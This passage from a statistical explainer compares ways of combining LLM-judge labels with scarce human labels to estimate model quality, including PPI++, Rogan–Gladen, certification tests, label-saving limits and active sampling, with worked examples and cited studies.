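The ranking in large samples is then:

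1. PPI++ with the best λ, maximum likelihood and the E[Y | f] estimator, which tie.
2. Plain PPI.
3. Rogan–Gladen.

Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI beats Rogan–Gladen for every judge that is better than chance but imperfect. This is easier to see from Fiedler's result that Rogan–Gladen is algebraically the same as PPI++ with λ set to 1/J, which is 1.40 for the chatbot. For yes-or-no labels, the best λ is at most 1, and 1/J is at least 1. Variance rises steadily as λ moves away from its best value, so plain PPI, which sets λ to 1, has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen.

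PPI++ can also be seen as an average of the human-only and Rogan–Gladen estimates, weighted by their precision. The chatbot's Rogan–Gladen estimate is about as precise as an estimate from 115 human labels. Adding the 200 real labels gives PPI++ the precision of about 315. So even when Rogan–Gladen is worse than human labels alone, a good method can use the information in it.

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, each evaluation had 2,000 items, of which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10%, and q₀ and q₁ ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. All the corrected intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. When q₀ and q₁ were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also contained the true value more often than the stated 90% when there were few human labels, and the estimates had more bias.

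### Graded scores

PPI++ no longer matches the best correction when the judge gives scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, people might see little difference between answers the judge scores 1 and 3, but a large one between answers it scores 4 and 5. PPI++ multiplies every score by a single λ, so each one-point step counts the same.

Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts answers into three groups without error and scores them 1, 2 and 3. The true average quality was 1 in the lowest group and 2 in the middle group, and they varied it from 3 to 9 in the top group. When the top group's average was 3, average quality was linear in the judge's score, and all the corrections gave equally wide intervals. As that average increased, PPI's intervals became the widest, followed by PPI++'s, and methods that estimated E[Y | f] flexibly gave the narrowest. All the methods kept the right coverage.

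Their set-up implies that, with the top group at 9, the variance left over per human label is 9 for plain PPI, 3 for the best straight line (PPI++) and 1 for separate group averages (the flexible fit). If judge labels are plentiful, PPI++ would therefore need three times as many human labels as the flexible fit to reach the same precision.

Separate averages work when a scale has few values and each has enough human labels. For a finer scale, an evaluator could fit a smooth curve. Chen and colleagues tried smooth curves only on the judge with three scores, where the curves did about as well as separate averages. With 50 human labels spread over a hundred-point scale, a flexible curve would probably fit noise, and a straight line may be better. Rogan–Gladen has no obvious counterpart for continuous scores, though Lee and colleagues extend it to several categories.

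### The test on Chatbot Arena

Chen and colleagues then compared the corrections on the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Based on the human votes, Claude Opus 4's win rate was 52.3% in 493 battles against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 49.6% in 414 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45.1% in 494 against Qwen3-235B. In each of the 1,000 random splits, they kept the human labels for 10% of the battles and used only the judge's labels for the other 90%.

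Both judges were poor at predicting the votes. Estimates of q₀ + q₁ ranged from 1.14 to 1.46, so J was between 0.14 and 0.46. These figures are rough, since each comes from fewer than 50 battles.

| Method | Width of the 90% interval | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, maximum likelihood, E[Y given f] | 0.27 to 0.30 | close to 90% |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 | slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |
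| Judge alone | very narrow | from 0% to nearly 100% |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the win rate, but they were 0.9 wide and so excluded almost no possible values. Lee and colleagues got widths of 0.18 to 0.27 with the same formula on the same site. The models they compared ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and a judge can probably tell such models apart more easily than two frontier models of 2025.

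The order matches the theory, but the test doesn't show that the judges saved any human labels. With 41 to 49 human labels and no judge, the usual formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the best corrected intervals. Tuned PPI++ should do no worse than human labels alone in large samples, so the small calibration sets or the way the variances were computed may explain the difference. The possible gain was small anyway because the judges were so weak.

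### Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes an evaluator needs to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, such as 28%, rather than estimate the rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that uses the judge's error rates. The evaluator calculates the failure rate the judge would report if the true rate were exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in q₀, q₁ and the judge's reported rate. The model passes if the judge reports a failure rate below the result.

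If the chatbot's true failure rate were exactly at the 28% limit, the judge would be expected to mark 33.7% of the answers as failures. The margin at the 5% significance level is 4.5 points, so the chatbot passes only if the judge marks less than 29.2%. The judge marked 30%, so the chatbot doesn't pass. With the 200 human labels alone, the chatbot passes if people find failures in less than 22.8% of the answers. They found failures in 20%, so the human labels were enough for the chatbot to pass, even though it didn't pass the judge-based test.

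Feng and colleagues don't dispute the ranking. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, with LLaMA judges from 2024, tests based on PPI usually certified good models more often than their own test did. They defend their test as a diagnostic tool because it shows whether a judge fails by missing bad answers or by flagging good ones, and lets an evaluator compare judges or prompts on both kinds of error. This is a reason to report q₀ and q₁, but the evaluator could report them and still use PPI++ for the decision.

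Their theorem allows the risk of certifying a bad model to exceed the chosen level by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the numbers of judge labels, human passes and human fails. This is weaker than their claim that the test keeps the risk at the chosen level in finite samples. If people found only five failures, the excess could matter, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be poor when failures are rare.

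Their most useful finding is that the judge-based test would beat every practical method, including PPI, if the evaluator knew q₀ and q₁ exactly. In the chatbot example, with known error rates, the 200 human and 2,000 judge labels would be worth about 1,000 human labels, compared with 315 for PPI++. Most of the judge's potential value is lost because 200 human labels give only a rough estimate of its error rates.

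### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to recover part of that value. They use maximum likelihood but restrict q₁ and the false positive rate, 1 − q₀, to set bounds. The bounds are 75% credible intervals from the same human labels, so they are loose when there are few labels and tighten as more are added.

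The method's mean squared error (the variance plus the square of the bias) was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ on toxic comments and on unsafe chatbot answers, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. A 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. When Shen and colleagues also grouped the items by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately, the error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest rival method.

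The ranking, in which no method beats PPI++, covers only methods whose bias vanishes in large samples, so these results don't contradict it. Shen and colleagues accept a little bias in exchange for less variance, which can help when there are few labels. The bounds mainly stop the estimate from following the noise in a small sample. They add no new information about the judge, because they come from labels that the likelihood already uses.

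An evaluator who takes the judge's error rates from somewhere else runs a larger risk. Shen and colleagues derive the bias that results from fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values, and more data does not remove it. When failures are rare, the false positive rate matters most. In the chatbot example, setting it one point too high lowers the estimated failure rate by 0.9 points, while the same mistake in q₁ lowers it by only 0.2. Setting the false positive rate five points too high would lower the estimate by about 4.5 points. The margin of error calculated by treating the error rates as known would be only ±2.5 points, so the interval would probably miss the true failure rate.

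Their theory covers only fixed bounds, not bounds estimated from the same labels. They also judge the method mainly by its mean squared error, but a low error doesn't guarantee that a 95% interval will contain the truth 95% of the time. PPI++ has the better-understood guarantee for claims that need a stated confidence.

### Using one calibration set for several models

The strongest practical argument for Rogan–Gladen is that the evaluator may be able to reuse q₀ and q₁. If a judge makes the same kinds of errors on every model's answers, an evaluator can estimate its error rates once and correct each new model's score without more human labels. PPI++, by contrast, needs human labels on answers from the model under evaluation. Lee and colleagues also point out that the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased when the share of passes changes but the judge's error rates do not.

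For the same reason, the calibration set doesn't need a natural mix of passes and fails. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten items of each kind, then collect more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. This shortened their intervals in simulations. The method requires a way to find passes and fails before people label them, and the resulting set is no longer a random sample, so standard PPI can't use it.

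Fiedler tested whether a judge's error rates carry over from one model to another. On the biology questions described earlier, he estimated Mistral Large's error rates from Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and applied them to Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
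| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, same number of human labels as with shared rates | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The shared correction made the judge's mistake more than twice as large. The judge had wrongly failed far more of Gemma's correct answers than of Qwen's. With the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers, the Rogan–Gladen formula counts nearly all of these wrongful fails as real ones and then divides by a J of only 0.38. Fiedler shows that any method that uses one model's calibration labels for another, including PPI++, has to divide by J to recover the difference between the two models.

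PPI++ with separate calibration sets got the direction of the lead right but overestimated its size by about ten points, and its interval excluded the true value. Doubling the number of human labels narrowed the interval, but it still excluded the true value. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so these misses may be partly due to chance. For Gemma's answers J was only about 0.09, and with such a weak judge PPI++ relies almost entirely on whichever questions happen to be in the calibration set.

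Before sharing a calibration set, he recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its interval. In biology the difference was −0.289, with an interval from −0.456 to −0.125, which is a clear warning against sharing. On mathematics questions, however, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. The check can therefore rule out sharing but can't show that it is safe. It also needs human labels for both models, which sharing was meant to avoid, and an evaluator who has those labels can use them directly in PPI++.

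## How many human labels can a judge save?

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. When judge labels are plentiful, PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a fraction ρ². In the chatbot example, ρ is 0.635, so PPI++ needs about 40% fewer human labels.

### From correlation to labels saved

Putting the best λ into the variance formula for PPI++ gives

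Var(Y)/n − [ Cov(Y, f)² / Var(f) ] × N / [ n(n + N) ].

By the definition of correlation, Cov(Y, f)² equals ρ² Var(Y) Var(f), so the expression simplifies to

[ Var(Y)/n ] × [ 1 − ρ² N/(n + N) ].

An estimate from human labels alone has variance Var(Y)/n, so adding the judge multiplies the variance by the second bracket, which approaches 1 − ρ² as N grows. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of human labels that would be equally precise on their own.

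The chatbot evaluator has 200 human labels and ten judge-only answers for each. The factor is 1 − 0.403 × 0.909, or 0.634, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 316 human labels without the judge. The table shows the results for other amounts of judging.

| Judge-only items per human label | Effective sample size of 200 human labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 250 |
| 2 | 273 |
| 5 | 301 |
| 10 | 316 |
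| 20 | 325 |
| 100 | 333 |
| Unlimited | 335 |

Increasing the number of judge-only answers per human label from 10 to 100 takes 18,000 more judge labels, which are equivalent to 17 human labels. In simulations with 50 human labels, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) also found, in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, that the gains levelled off at about 10 to 20 judge-only answers per human label.

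Because the correlation is squared, mediocre judges save very few human labels. With unlimited judge labels, a correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the human labels, 0.5 saves 25%, 0.7 saves 49% and 0.9 saves 81%. Some papers instead report the growth in effective sample size, 1/(1 − ρ²), which gives a larger figure for the same judge. For example, a judge that saves 40% of the human labels multiplies the effective sample size by 1.67.

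### Planning the number of labels

An evaluator usually has to decide how many labels to buy before seeing any results. Suppose she wants to detect a difference of Δ from some reference value. For a test at the 5% significance level to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the standard error can be at most S = Δ/2.80. Chen, Guo and Li set the variance of PPI++ equal to S² and solve for n. They treat N as fixed, because the pool of unlabelled items often is. The smallest sufficient n is

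{ Var(Y) − S²N + √[ (Var(Y) − S²N)² + 4S²N Var(Y)(1 − ρ²) ] } / (2S²).

Suppose the chatbot's failure rate is 20% and the evaluator wants to show that it differs from a limit of 25%. With human labels alone, the evaluator would need about 500 of them. With 2,000 judge-only answers added, the formula gives about 330 human labels, compared with 300 from the ρ² shortcut. With only 500 judge-only answers, the formula gives about 390.

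The shortcut badly underestimates the number of human labels needed when the judge is excellent and the pool is small. In one application, Chen, Guo and Li planned a study of the share of two cell types in the pancreas. Without a predictor, the study needed 785 hand-labelled cells. By the shortcut, a predictor with ρ² = 0.97 would reduce that to about 24, but with 500 unlabelled cells, the formula gave 325. Even with a perfect predictor, the study would need nearly 800 cells in total, counting both labelled and unlabelled ones.

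Gains were smaller with ordinary predictors. For average blood pressure, a model using age, sex, race and body measurements had a ρ² of 0.26 and reduced the number of patients needed from 187 to 142.

The judge saves very few human labels when the outcome is rare. In a set of skin images of which 1.8% showed melanoma, the best of three classifiers ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 83% of the time. Yet ρ² was below 0.05 for all three, and the best classifier reduced the number of human labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296.

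The chatbot judge would have the same problem if the chatbot failed on 1.8% of answers instead of 20%. With the judge's sensitivity still at 0.85 and its specificity at 0.8625, ρ² would fall from 0.40 to 0.07, and nine in ten of its failure marks would be false alarms. This matters for safety evaluations, where failures are often rare and a judge with reasonable error rates may save almost no human labels under random sampling.

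The planner therefore needs an estimate of ρ² for their data, usually from a small pilot. For yes-or-no labels, the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity determine ρ². For numerical scores, published R² values computed from the mean squared error are safe to use because they can't exceed ρ², so they lead the planner to collect too many labels rather than too few.

Chen, Guo and Li checked their formulas against 1,000 simulated studies per setting and found that the predictions were close except with very few labels. They warn of noticeable errors below 20 labels. With 20 yes-or-no labels and a judge that was right 95% of the time, the formula overstated the power by about 10%. Such a judge makes no errors on 20 items about 36% of the time, and the estimated variance of its errors is then zero. Some kinds of data need more than 20 labels. With strongly skewed outcomes and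 few labels, the predicted power was off by up to 14 percentage points.

### When the judge makes the estimate worse

With unlimited judge labels, plain PPI gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone only if Var(f − Y) is smaller than Var(Y). For yes-or-no labels, Var(f − Y) is the judge's error rate minus the square of its mean error. If people pass half the items, Var(Y) is 0.25, so a judge that makes as many wrongful passes as wrongful fails must have an error rate below 25%. The limit is somewhat higher if the judge makes one kind of error more often than the other.

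The judges on Chatbot Arena did not meet this threshold. The win rates there were close to one half, and the estimates of q₀ + q₁ imply that the judges were wrong on roughly 27% to 43% of the comparisons. This explains why plain PPI gave much wider intervals than the human votes alone.

The limit on the judge's error rate is stricter for rarer outcomes. At a failure rate of 20%, Var(Y) is 0.16, and a judge with balanced errors must be wrong on fewer than 16% of items. At a failure rate of 5%, it must be wrong on fewer than 4.75%. A judge that labeled every item a success would be wrong on only 5% of items, but its labels would give no information about which items failed.

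PPI++ avoids this harm in large samples by giving a poor judge a λ near zero. With few human labels, though, the estimate of λ is unreliable, and *No Free Lunch* works out how much this worsens the final estimate. For example, if the judge labels at random, its labels will still correlate with the human ones by chance, so PPI++ gives them some weight and adds noise to the final estimate.

If the human and judge labels follow a joint normal distribution and judge labels are unlimited, the variance of PPI++ relative to that of human labels alone is

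1 + [ 1 − (n − 2)ρ² ] / (n − 1).

PPI++ therefore improves on the human labels exactly when the size of the correlation is greater than 1/√(n − 2).

Alternatively, one can split the labels in half, estimate λ on each half, apply each estimate to the other half, and average the two results. This keeps the final estimate exactly unbiased, but each λ comes from half as many labels, so the correlation must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2).

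| Human labels | Correlation needed, λ from all labels | Correlation needed, split labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Most judges in use would pass these tests at 50 labels, and using one that fails increases variance only modestly. With 20 labels and a useless judge, PPI++ has 5% more variance than human labels alone, or 11% more with splitting.

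Real labels are rarely normal, and the main theorem in *No Free Lunch* covers any distribution with finite fourth moments, for the split version with unlimited judge labels. Write C for the true covariance of Y and f, and Ĉ for its estimate from half of the labels. Splitting improves on human labels alone exactly when

E[ (Ĉ − C)² ] + 2[ Cov(Y, f²) − 2C E(f) ]² / [ n Var(f) ] < C².

The first term is the expected squared error in estimating the covariance. The second arises because each half is used once to estimate λ and once to estimate θ, which makes the two results dependent. For evenly divided yes-or-no labels and a judge that is equally good at recognising passes and fails, the second term is zero. To meet the condition, the judge must then be right on more than about 66% of items when there are 20 human labels, or 60% when there are 50. Even in samples this small, the accuracy PPI++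 requires is lower than the 75% required by plain PPI.

*No Free Lunch* reports experiments on a dataset from the *PPI++* paper, with predictions from AlphaFold, a protein-structure model. Each estimate came from one of many repeated samples of fewer than 50 labels and was compared with the average over the full dataset. Although the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels, PPI++ needed about 10 labels to beat the labelled data alone, and the split version needed about 20. The formula for normal data puts both thresholds below 10, so it is too optimistic for data like these. Adding noise to the predictions increased the number of labels needed.

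### Intervals that are too narrow

The interval is a bigger problem than the loss of precision, because the usual variance estimate treats λ as known in advance. With unlimited judge labels, that estimate is the sample variance of Y minus a nonnegative quantity, all divided by n. The PPI++ interval is therefore narrower than the human-only one even when the judge labels at random and the true error is larger.

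With 20 AlphaFold labels, the ordinary PPI++ intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the human-only intervals did. Splitting the labels brought coverage back to about the human-only level, and the split version's intervals widened with weaker predictions, as they should. In these experiments, however, the ordinary version usually had the lower mean squared error.

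Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found the same weakness in tests that compare two systems. They simulated pairs of equally good systems with 20 human-labelled items and 800 judge-only ones. A test at the 5% level should declare a winner in 5% of such comparisons. The test based on PPI++ declared one in 7% to 9% when the correlation was 0.3, and in 10% to 12% when it was 0.7. False alarms were more frequent with a better judge, presumably because the test then relies more on the estimated covariance. When the test used the true variances and covariance instead of estimates, the rate fell to between 4% and 5%.

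This is worse than the planning study suggests. Chen, Guo and Li reported false-alarm rates of 4% to 6%, but their simulations generally used the best λ instead of an estimated one.

For small samples, Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test. Each round randomly flips the sign of each item's difference between the two systems, for the human and judge scores together, and re-estimates λ. After a thousand rounds, the test counts how often these random flips gave a lead as large as the observed one. Its false-alarm rate stayed at about 5% in every setting, but it detects real differences less often. It also assumes that the differences are symmetric around their mean.

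### Evaluating a model that is better than the judge

Evaluators most need help with new models, which may be more capable than any available judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that when a model is more capable than the judge, the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

The theorem assumes yes-or-no labels from both people and the judge. Let θ be the share of the evaluated model's answers that people pass. If the judge agrees with people on at least half the items but on no more than a share θ, then ρ² is at most one half. PPI++ with the best λ is the most precise unbiased method for such labels, so an unbiased method can save at most half the human labels, however many judge labels it uses.

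To see why, suppose people pass 900 of a model's 1,000 answers and fail the other 100, and the judge disagrees with them on at least 100 answers. If the judge catches h of the 100 bad answers, it wrongly passes the other 100 − h. To reach at least 100 errors in total, it must also wrongly fail at least h good answers. At least half of the judge's fail marks are therefore wrong.

The most useful judge that fits these conditions catches all 100 bad answers and wrongly fails 100 good ones. Its ρ² is 0.44, which makes each human label worth 1.8. In general, the best possible multiplier under the theorem's conditions is twice the model's pass rate, 2θ. It is 1.4 for a model that passes 70% of the time and approaches two only for a nearly perfect model.

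High agreement alone doesn't mean a judge will save human labels. If people pass 99% of a model's answers and the judge passes a random 99%, the two agree on 98% of items and the judge has no bias on average, but ρ is zero. Dorner and colleagues show that such judges exist at every agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%. To know how many labels a judge will save, an evaluator therefore needs ρ², not the agreement rate.

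They tested the limit with judges of the GPT-4 era. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the answer key with the judge's answers. The best possible multiplier stayed below two, often far below, except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, the best possible multiplier with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.

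Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. Instead of yes-or-no labels, Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer. The multiplier rose for every model they tested, but it stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for GPT-4. They also prove a version of the limit for these scores, but only for PPI++, not for every unbiased estimator.

### When the limit does not apply

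The limit is based on comparing the judge's agreement rate with the model's pass rate, which compares their abilities fairly only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. When checking an answer is much easier than producing it, the judge can make far fewer errors than the model, which raises the limit. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many errors as the model could make each human label worth up to four.

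Recent judges on rubric-based tasks have exceeded a multiplier of two. On the legal benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agreed with the attorneys on 87% of criteria, while the answers met only 68% of them. Its ρ² was 0.54, so with unlimited judge labels each attorney label would be worth about 2.2. On CheckerBench, Claude Opus 5 had a ρ² of 0.73, which gives a multiplier of about 3.6. Dorner and colleagues' experiments are therefore an outdated guide to how many human labels judges can save, but these figures don't contradict their theorem.

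The theorem implies that a fixed judge becomes less useful as the evaluated models improve. If a new model met 90% of the legal criteria and Gemini kept the same sensitivity and specificity, Gemini would agree with the attorneys on 86% of the criteria, which is lower than the model's 90% score. The multiplier would drop from 2.2 to about 1.4.

The limit also doesn't cover weaker models, which companies often deploy because they are cheap. It doesn't cover estimators that accept some bias, or ones that take the judge's error rates from another source, which carries risks. It applies only when people label a random sample, so choosing the items more cleverly can save more labels. Dorner and colleagues tried one such scheme, which divides the items into groups and corrects each group separately. For frontier models, adding the judge to this scheme still rarely helped more than doubling the number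 of human labels would.

### Savings in translation and search

Many evaluations compare two systems to find which is better and by how much. Both systems usually answer the same prompts, so the evaluator can treat the difference between their human scores on a prompt as Y and the difference between their judge scores as f. The saving is then the squared correlation between these two differences.

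Gao and colleagues tested this on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, with 11 to 17 systems each. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 sentences with human scores and 800 with automatic scores only. Combining the two gave narrower intervals than the human scores alone, with coverage close to 95%. MetricX, a modern translation metric, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU, an older one that counts words shared with a reference translation. When they used only automatic scores from GEMBA, a language-model judge from 2023, the 95% intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time.

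The savings were probably modest for most metrics. Across all metrics and pairs of systems, the average correlation with human score differences was between 0.17 and 0.25, depending on the dataset. At a correlation of 0.25, a judge saves about 6% of the labels. The same metrics had average correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with human scores of individual systems, so a judge that looks useful for grading one system may be much less useful for comparing two.

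Rating both systems on the same sentences often saved more labels than the metrics did. If people had scored different sentences for each system, the variance of the human-only comparison would have been 16% to 181% higher on average, depending on the dataset. With automatic scores included, the increase would have been 11% to 167%. An evaluator with a small budget should therefore pair the items before considering a judge.

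Gao and colleagues suggest choosing an automatic metric by its average squared correlation with human labels over all pairs of systems, which estimates the share of human labels it would save. This ranked metrics substantially differently from scoring them on how well they reproduce the human ranking of systems. The measure requires a reasonable number of labels, because squared correlations are too high in small samples. With 20 labels, a judge that labels at random would appear to save 5% of human labels on average.

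In search evaluation, Divekar reports a larger gain with few human labels. On ESCI, a dataset of shopping queries, adding judge labels to 30 human annotations lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. The variance fell by 38%, making the estimate about as precise as one from 48 human annotations alone. If both standard errors were computed from a single set of 30 annotations, the real gain could be smaller, because the usual formula tends to understate the error of PPI++ in samples of that size.

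## Which items should people label?

All the savings calculated so far assume that people label a random sample. If the judge is right on 90% of items, nine in ten human labels only confirm a correct verdict. An evaluator who has some idea which items the judge gets wrong can send those items to people more often. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the selection is still random and the evaluator knows each item's chance of being selected.

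### Known sampling probabilities

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give every item its own sampling probability, π, and send the item to a person with that probability. An item that nobody labels contributes its judge label, f, to the average. An item that a person labels contributes

f + (Y − f)/π.

The factor 1/π is an inverse-probability weight. An item with π = 0.05 has a one in twenty chance of getting a human label, so if it gets one, its correction is multiplied by 20 to make up for similar items that nobody checked.

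To see why the estimate is unbiased, average one item's contribution over the random draw. The item always contributes f, and with probability π it also contributes (Y − f)/π, so the average is

f + π × (Y − f)/π = Y.

On average, each item contributes its human label, however bad the judge is. This requires only that π is above zero for every item, because an item with no chance of selection keeps its judge label, including any errors.

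Write M for the total number of items, n + N, where n is now the expected number of human labels. The variance of the estimate is

{ Var(Y) + E[ (Y − f)² (1/π − 1) ] } / M.

The first term would remain even if people labelled every item, because the M items are a sample. The second term arises because people label only some of the items, and it is large when π is small on items that the judge gets wrong.

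If every item has the same probability, n/M, of being labelled by a person, the estimate is the judge's average over all M items minus its mean error on the items people labelled. This is PPI with the AIPW weight for λ, except that the number of human labels varies a little from draw to draw.

The evaluator can base π on anything known before the human label arrives, including the judge's verdict and confidence. Standard PPI does not allow this, because it gives every calibration item the same weight.

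### The square-root rule

Suppose the items fall into two groups that the evaluator can tell apart. The judge is wrong on 5% of the items in the first group, which makes up 90% of the total, and on 40% of the items in the second. People can label 10% of all items in expectation. With yes-or-no labels, (Y − f)² is 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 otherwise, so its average is the overall error rate, 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085. Under uniform sampling, the second term of the variance is 0.085 × (1/0.1 − 1) = 0.765.

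It seems natural to make π proportional to the error probability, so that people label the hard items eight times as often. The probabilities are then 0.0588 and 0.4706, and the term becomes

0.9 × 0.05/0.0588 + 0.1 × 0.40/0.4706 − 0.085 = 0.765.

Sampling items with probability π proportional to their error probability gives no more precision than uniform sampling. The extra precision on the hard items exactly offsets the lost precision on the easy ones, whatever the mix of error rates. This is because the error probability divided by π is then the same for every item, and the labelling budget fixes that ratio at its average under uniform sampling.

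The best rule makes the labeling probability π proportional to the square root of the error probability. People then label the hard items only 2.8 times as often as the easy ones, and the term falls to about 0.615.

| Sampling rule | π, easy items | π, hard items | Variance term from labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.765 |
| Proportional to the error probability | 0.059 | 0.471 | 0.765 |
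| Proportional to its square root | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.615 |
| Half uniform, half proportional | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.622 |

With the square-root rule, the evaluator needs about 18% fewer human labels than with uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

This agrees with the rule that Zrnic and Candès derive, in which π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error given what is known about the item. For yes-or-no labels, however, they set π proportional to min(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the label is 1. If p is well calibrated, min(p, 1 − p) is the chance that the more likely label is wrong, so this is the proportional rule, which gains nothing on its own. For numerical scores, they train a second model to predict the size of the error, |Y − f|. That works better because the typical size of a numerical error is usually close to proportional to the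 square root of its expected square.

Zrnic and Candès mix the yes-or-no rule with uniform sampling, mainly to stop π from getting too small, and this mixing also makes the rule worth using. The variance is a convex function of the share of uniform sampling, so if the yes-or-no rule and uniform sampling have the same variance on their own, any mix of the two has less. In the example, a half-and-half mix achieves nearly all of the possible gain.

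### Batch and sequential sampling

In the batch version, the evaluator sets all the probabilities at once:

1. Have the judge grade all M items and give each an uncertainty score.
2. Scale the scores so that the probabilities add up to n, and mix them with the uniform rate.
3. Draw the items at random, send them to people, and average the M contributions.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the contributions, divided by √M. As with PPI, this relies on the normal approximation. Zrnic and Candès also give wider intervals that hold at any sample size, but these require labels with known limits and a minimum value for π.

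In the sequential version, the evaluator works through the items one at a time and, unlike in standard PPI, can retrain the judge on the human labels as they come in. The evaluator can also revise the sampling rule along the way. Each item's judge label and π are fixed before anyone sees its human label, so each contribution still has expected value θ given the earlier data. Earlier items must keep their original judge labels even after the judge improves. The interval also requires that the judge and the sampling rule stabilize as the sample grows, and that no single contribution dominates the total.

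A sequential evaluator can run out of labels early or finish with some unused. Zrnic and Candès therefore compare the number of labels used so far with an even schedule and limit π when it is ahead of that schedule. They also use up any surplus at regular intervals, regardless of the uncertainty scores, because a model that is confident about everything would otherwise leave much of the budget unused.

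They tested the batch version on two approval questions from a survey after the 2020 US election, on the relation between age and income in census data, and on a question about protein structure. For the survey and the census, they trained a prediction model on half of the data and sampled from the other half. The table shows how many fewer labels active inference needed for an interval of the same width.

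| Estimated quantity | Saving over human or laboratory labels alone | Saving over uniform sampling with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Effect of age on income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Protein odds ratio | over 75% | 20% to 25% |

Over 1,000 repeated draws, the 90% intervals contained the full-data value about 90% of the time. The first column overstates the benefit of active sampling. If active inference needs 15% of the usual labels, and that is 25% fewer than uniform sampling needs, then uniform sampling needs about 20%. Most of the reduction in labels for Biden's approval therefore came from the predictions, and choosing which respondents to label added a few percentage points. The counts also exclude the labels used to train the prediction models, none of which was a language-model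 judge.

The much larger gain on the census question fits the square-root rule. Income is numerical, so the practical rule was already close to the best one, and Zrnic and Candès used almost no uniform sampling for that question. Prediction errors for income probably also vary far more from person to person than errors on a yes-or-no question can.

The experiment with the sequential version started with a model trained on only 10 survey responses and retrained it after every 100 new ones. It needed about 30% to 35% fewer labels than uniform sampling and 40% to 45% fewer than active sampling, both of which kept the initial model. Some of that gain comes from improving the model rather than from choosing better items. The larger saving over active sampling also implies that active sampling did worse than uniform sampling with the poor initial model.

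### When the judge's uncertainty is wrong

Suppose the judge in the example is overconfident on the easy items, so the evaluator sets π at 0.01 for them and 0.91 for the hard ones. The judge still gets 5% of the easy items wrong, and each of those errors that people find now has a weight of 100. The variance term rises from 0.765 to 4.46.

With 2,000 items, half of which deserve a pass, the 95% margin would be ±0.095, compared with ±0.044 under uniform sampling and ±0.069 from the 200 human labels alone. People would label about 18 of the 1,800 easy items, and there would be a 41% chance that they found no judge errors among them, which would make the interval far too narrow. Each error they did find would move the estimate by five points. The estimate is unbiased, so its errors would average out over many repetitions, but that doesn't help someone who runs the evaluation once.

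Mixing in uniform sampling prevents most of the increase in variance. If half of each probability comes from the uniform rate, π is at least 0.05 and no weight exceeds 20. The variance term is then 0.81, only slightly higher than under uniform sampling.

A fixed half-and-half mix can still be too close to uniform sampling when the judge is good, or too far from it when the judge is bad. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mix from the data. People first label a batch of items, which the evaluator uses to estimate the judge's expected squared error on every other item. Because these estimates may be poor, Li and colleagues allow them to be wrong by up to a set total amount and choose the mix with the lowest worst-case variance, rather than the lowest estimated variance. Cross-validation sets the amount, so worse error estimates lead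 to sampling that is closer to uniform.

They recommend a geometric mix, which multiplies a power of the active probability by a power of the uniform one and rescales the result. An equal mix makes π proportional to the square root of the active probability, which turns the proportional rule into the square-root rule. This may help explain why the geometric mix did best of the three they compared on the election survey.

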